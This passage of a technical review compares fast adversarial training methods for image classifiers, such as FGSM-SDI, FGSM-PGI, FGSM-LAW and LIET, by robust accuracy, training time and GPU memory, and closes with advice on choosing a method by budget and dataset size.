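The smoothing term accounts for 5.7 of the 6.9 points gained. Some earlier methods also add a smoothing term to the attack itself, but in this comparison, doing so raised training time from 73 to 102 minutes and improved accuracy under AutoAttack by less than a point.

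The selective averaging is useful on its own. Ordinary averaging of FGSM-RS weights ended at 0.0%, because the average included weights from after the collapse. Jia and colleagues include a batch's weights only if accuracy on the attacked images is at most 82% of accuracy on the clean ones, since a higher ratio suggests that the attack has stopped working. (One sentence in their paper states this rule in reverse, but the formula is correct.) With this rule, the averaged classifier reached 46.53% in 52 minutes, which is 1.4 points below FGSM-SDI and one minute longer than FGSM-RS.

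LIET (label information elimination training) is based on a different explanation of catastrophic overfitting. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) builds on evidence that single-step perturbations contain information about the correct label, which the classifier learns to use instead of the image. It also finds that, after a collapse, the label information of some images transfers to others. This explanation is close to the backdoor account of catastrophic overfitting. LIET tries to remove the label information during training.

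### Why the 2023 comparisons lead to different advice

Jia and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. In one comparison they changed only the starting point and left out every smoothing term. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint:

| Starting point alone | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift of ±ε/2 | 42.37 | 51 |
| Perturbation from the previous epoch | 42.84 | 51 |
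| Prior-guided start of FGSM-PGI | 43.26 | 51 |
| Generator | 47.91 | 83 |

The generator leads by more than four points, and the history-based starts barely improve on noise. Part of the generator's lead comes from its second attack gradient, since two-step PGD training, which also uses two, reached 44.14% in 77 minutes.

In the other comparison they tested each method with everything its designers recommend:

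| Classifier and complete method | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FGSM-SDI | 85.25 | 51.79 | 47.91 | 83 min |
| ResNet-18, FGSM-PGI | 81.72 | 54.17 | 49.00 | 73 min |
| ResNet-18, FGSM-LAW | 81.36 | 56.36 | 49.22 | 81 min |
| ResNet-18, PGD-10 training | 82.65 | 52.27 | 48.93 | 265 min |
| WRN-34-10, FGSM-SDI | 86.40 | 54.60 | 51.17 | 9.4 h |
| WRN-34-10, FGSM-PGI | 85.09 | 56.40 | 50.11 | 8.3 h |
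| WRN-34-10, FGSM-LAW | 84.78 | 59.12 | 52.29 | 9.2 h |
| WRN-34-10, PGD-10 training | 85.17 | 54.87 | 51.67 | 31.9 h |

With ResNet-18, FGSM-SDI falls to last place under AutoAttack and takes longer to train than the other fast methods. Its own result hasn't changed, but the competing methods gained five or six points from smoothing, which FGSM-SDI doesn't use.

The first comparison, which favours the generator, therefore applies to someone who has already chosen a training loss and can change only the starting point. Someone designing a whole training run can choose between two additions to training with a random start, which takes 51 minutes and reaches 42.37% accuracy. The second gradient and the generator add 32 minutes and raise accuracy to 47.91%. The smoothing term of FGSM-LAW adds 22 minutes and raises it to 48.05%, without needing a second network.

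The ranking changes with the larger WRN-34-10, where the generator (FGSM-SDI) beats FGSM-PGI by 1.1 points under AutoAttack and has higher clean accuracy. FGSM-LAW beats both and takes slightly less time than FGSM-SDI. These figures appear to come from single runs, so differences of about one point could be due to chance. Jia and colleagues also seem to have chosen FGSM-LAW's settings using the test images, since its main result matches the best row of their tuning experiments.

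Smoothing makes PGD a less reliable test. For FGSM-LAW with WRN-34-10, accuracy falls by 6.8 points from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, compared with 3.4 for FGSM-SDI and 3.2 for PGD-10 training. FGSM-PGI would seem to beat the generator on the larger network if we looked only at PGD-50.

Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. With ResNet-18, FGSM-SDI's accuracy on unaltered images is 3.5 points higher than FGSM-PGI's and 3.9 points higher than FGSM-LAW's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.1 and 1.3 points lower. FGSM-SDI may therefore be the better choice for a classifier that will rarely face attacks. The trade-off matters more with larger perturbation budgets, because robust training then lowers clean accuracy more, according to *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

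Nobody appears to have published a method that combines a generator's starting point with a smoothing term. Based on the timings above, training ResNet-18 this way would take about 105 minutes. The two gains are unlikely to add up fully, because smoothing makes a single step from a poor starting point more reliable, which leaves less for a good starting point to improve. If they did add up fully, accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 53.6%, almost five points above PGD-10 training.

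### The FastAT Benchmark

The 2023 figures come from researchers comparing their own methods with others. Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to make such comparisons fairer. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times for 100 epochs, with the same classifier, learning rate schedule and data augmentation. They forbade extra training data and chose checkpoints using held-out images instead of the test set.

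Two shared settings raise the results. One is weight averaging. The other is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training time:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.09%, 32 min | 21.42%, 34 min | 16.33%, 2.3 h |
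| N-FGSM | 47.77%, 32 min | 24.86%, 34 min | 18.79%, 2.3 h |
| FGSM-UAP, one perturbation | 49.44%, 43 min | 25.84%, 44 min | 18.90%, 3.1 h |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89%, 44 min | 26.29%, 44 min | 19.55%, 3.1 h |
| LIET | 49.99%, 43 min | 26.64%, 39 min | 19.88%, 3.2 h |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49%, 117 min | 26.90%, 117 min | 19.77%, 7.9 h |

On CIFAR-10, LIET and FGSM-PGI come within 0.6 points of PGD training and take less than 40% as long. N-FGSM is about two points behind them but takes a quarter less time than they do. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET matches PGD training.

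The benchmark also lists a PGD run without weight averaging, at 44.33% on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao describe averaging as common to all methods, but this run evidently didn't use it, so the fast methods should be compared with the PGD row in the table instead.

Rankings can change when methods are compared under the same settings. In the paper that introduced FGSM-UAP, Pan and colleagues reported that it beat FGSM-PGI on Tiny ImageNet by 0.5 to 3.1 points under AutoAttack, depending on the version and checkpoint. But they used weight averaging for their own method and copied the FGSM-PGI figures from a paper that did not use it. In the benchmark, both methods use weight averaging, and FGSM-PGI beats every version of FGSM-UAP on that dataset.

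Pan and Yao list no generator-based method, so how FGSM-SDI would rank under these conditions is unknown. Its 2022 result of 47.91% can't be compared with the benchmark's figures because training conditions affect results too much. N-FGSM reaches 43.96% with ResNet-18 in the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues and 47.77% in the benchmark, a difference as large as the generator's whole lead over two-step PGD.

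The benchmark does give a target for a future test of FGSM-SDI. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-SDI took 1.63 times as long as FGSM-RS, which would be about 52 minutes in this benchmark. NuAT, a smoothing method, reaches 50.10% under AutoAttack in 49 minutes, so FGSM-SDI would have to exceed that accuracy to justify its time. On Tiny ImageNet, it would have to exceed LIET's 19.88% in about 3.8 hours.

### Memory

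Memory is the strongest case for a generator over FGSM-PGI. A generator stores nothing for individual images, while the storage for FGSM-PGI grows with both the number of images and their size. Pan and Yao measured peak memory on the graphics card:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (GB) | Tiny ImageNet (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS or N-FGSM | 1.39 | 4.56 |
| FGSM-UAP, one perturbation | 1.40 | 4.58 |
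| LIET | 1.40 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 2.54 | 18.57 |

FGSM-UAP uses the same smoothing term as FGSM-PGI, so nearly all of the 14 GB difference between them on Tiny ImageNet comes from storing perturbations. Storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value of the 100,000 training images takes 4.9 GB, and FGSM-PGI needs to store at least two such numbers per pixel value, one for the starting perturbation and one for the running total.

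No one has published a measurement of FGSM-SDI's memory use. For a batch of 128 Tiny ImageNet images, the outputs of the generator's convolutions would take about 0.4 GB, and its other layers could triple that. A reasonable estimate for total training memory is five or six gigabytes. That is far less than FGSM-PGI needs, but LIET and FGSM-UAP need even less, so low memory use alone isn't a reason to choose a generator over them.

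A program can also keep the stored perturbations in the computer's main memory and copy only the current batch's share to the graphics card, which makes FGSM-PGI feasible on Tiny ImageNet with an ordinary card. ImageNet is harder because storing one 32-bit perturbation for each of its 1.28 million training images would take about 770 GB at 224 by 224 pixels.

For that reason, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* tested only FGSM-BP, which keeps one batch of perturbations, on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of eight levels, FGSM-BP reached 14.33% accuracy under PGD-50 after 63.7 hours of training, compared with 21.61% after 66.8 hours for FGSM-SDI. At four levels, FGSM-BP reached 34.93% and FGSM-SDI reached 36.63%. FGSM-BP's clean accuracy was about five points higher at both budgets. This is the best result for FGSM-SDI's generator against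 a method without one, although neither classifier was tested with AutoAttack.

### Advice by budget, memory and dataset size

If there is time for only two classifier passes per batch, N-FGSM with weight averaging is a good default for everyday photographs. It takes as long as FGSM-RS, needs no extra memory and was far more reliable. For medical images or other unusual data, SORA is the safer choice among the two-pass methods. Two-step PGD is also worth running, since it did better than SORA on PathMNIST.

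Shortening the run is often a better way to save time than simplifying the method. In Jia and colleagues' tests on the 30-epoch schedule, FGSM-PGI reached 46.65% accuracy under AutoAttack in 22 minutes, FGSM-LAW reached 46.93% in 24 minutes, and FGSM-SDI reached 46.21% in 24 minutes. A tuned random start reached only 42.37% after 110 epochs, which took 51 minutes.

With three passes and a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI and LIET have the best evidence, from three runs each under the same conditions. Storing FGSM-PGI's perturbations takes only about one extra gigabyte at this size. FGSM-LAW looks equally good in its designers' tests, but it isn't in the benchmark. A generator is hard to justify here unless clean accuracy matters more than the last percentage point of robustness.

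For datasets like Tiny ImageNet, the choice depends on graphics card memory. When memory is scarce, LIET is the first choice, because it was also the most robust fast method on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-UAP with one perturbation per class is a simple substitute, with 19.19% accuracy under AutoAttack and 4.60 GB of memory use.

At ImageNet scale, the choice is less clear. A generator is a serious candidate, especially with a budget of eight levels, and so is FGSM-LAW, which also stores nothing per image. At four levels, FGSM-LAW reached 30.12% accuracy under AutoAttack in 62.3 hours, while PGD-10 training reached 34.96% in 211.2 hours. That gap of almost five points is much larger than on CIFAR-10, so anyone who needs the most robust classifier at this scale should plan for the longer PGD-10 run.

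When training time isn't a constraint, PGD-10 with weight averaging is the simplest strong option. It had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the benchmark. It also uses no more memory than FGSM-RS and has no generator or smoothing term to tune.

Anyone who still wants to try a generator should use a large classifier, where running the second network adds little to the training time. They should also train FGSM-LAW on the same data for comparison. If the generator does worse, the next thing to try is adding the smoothing term to its loss.
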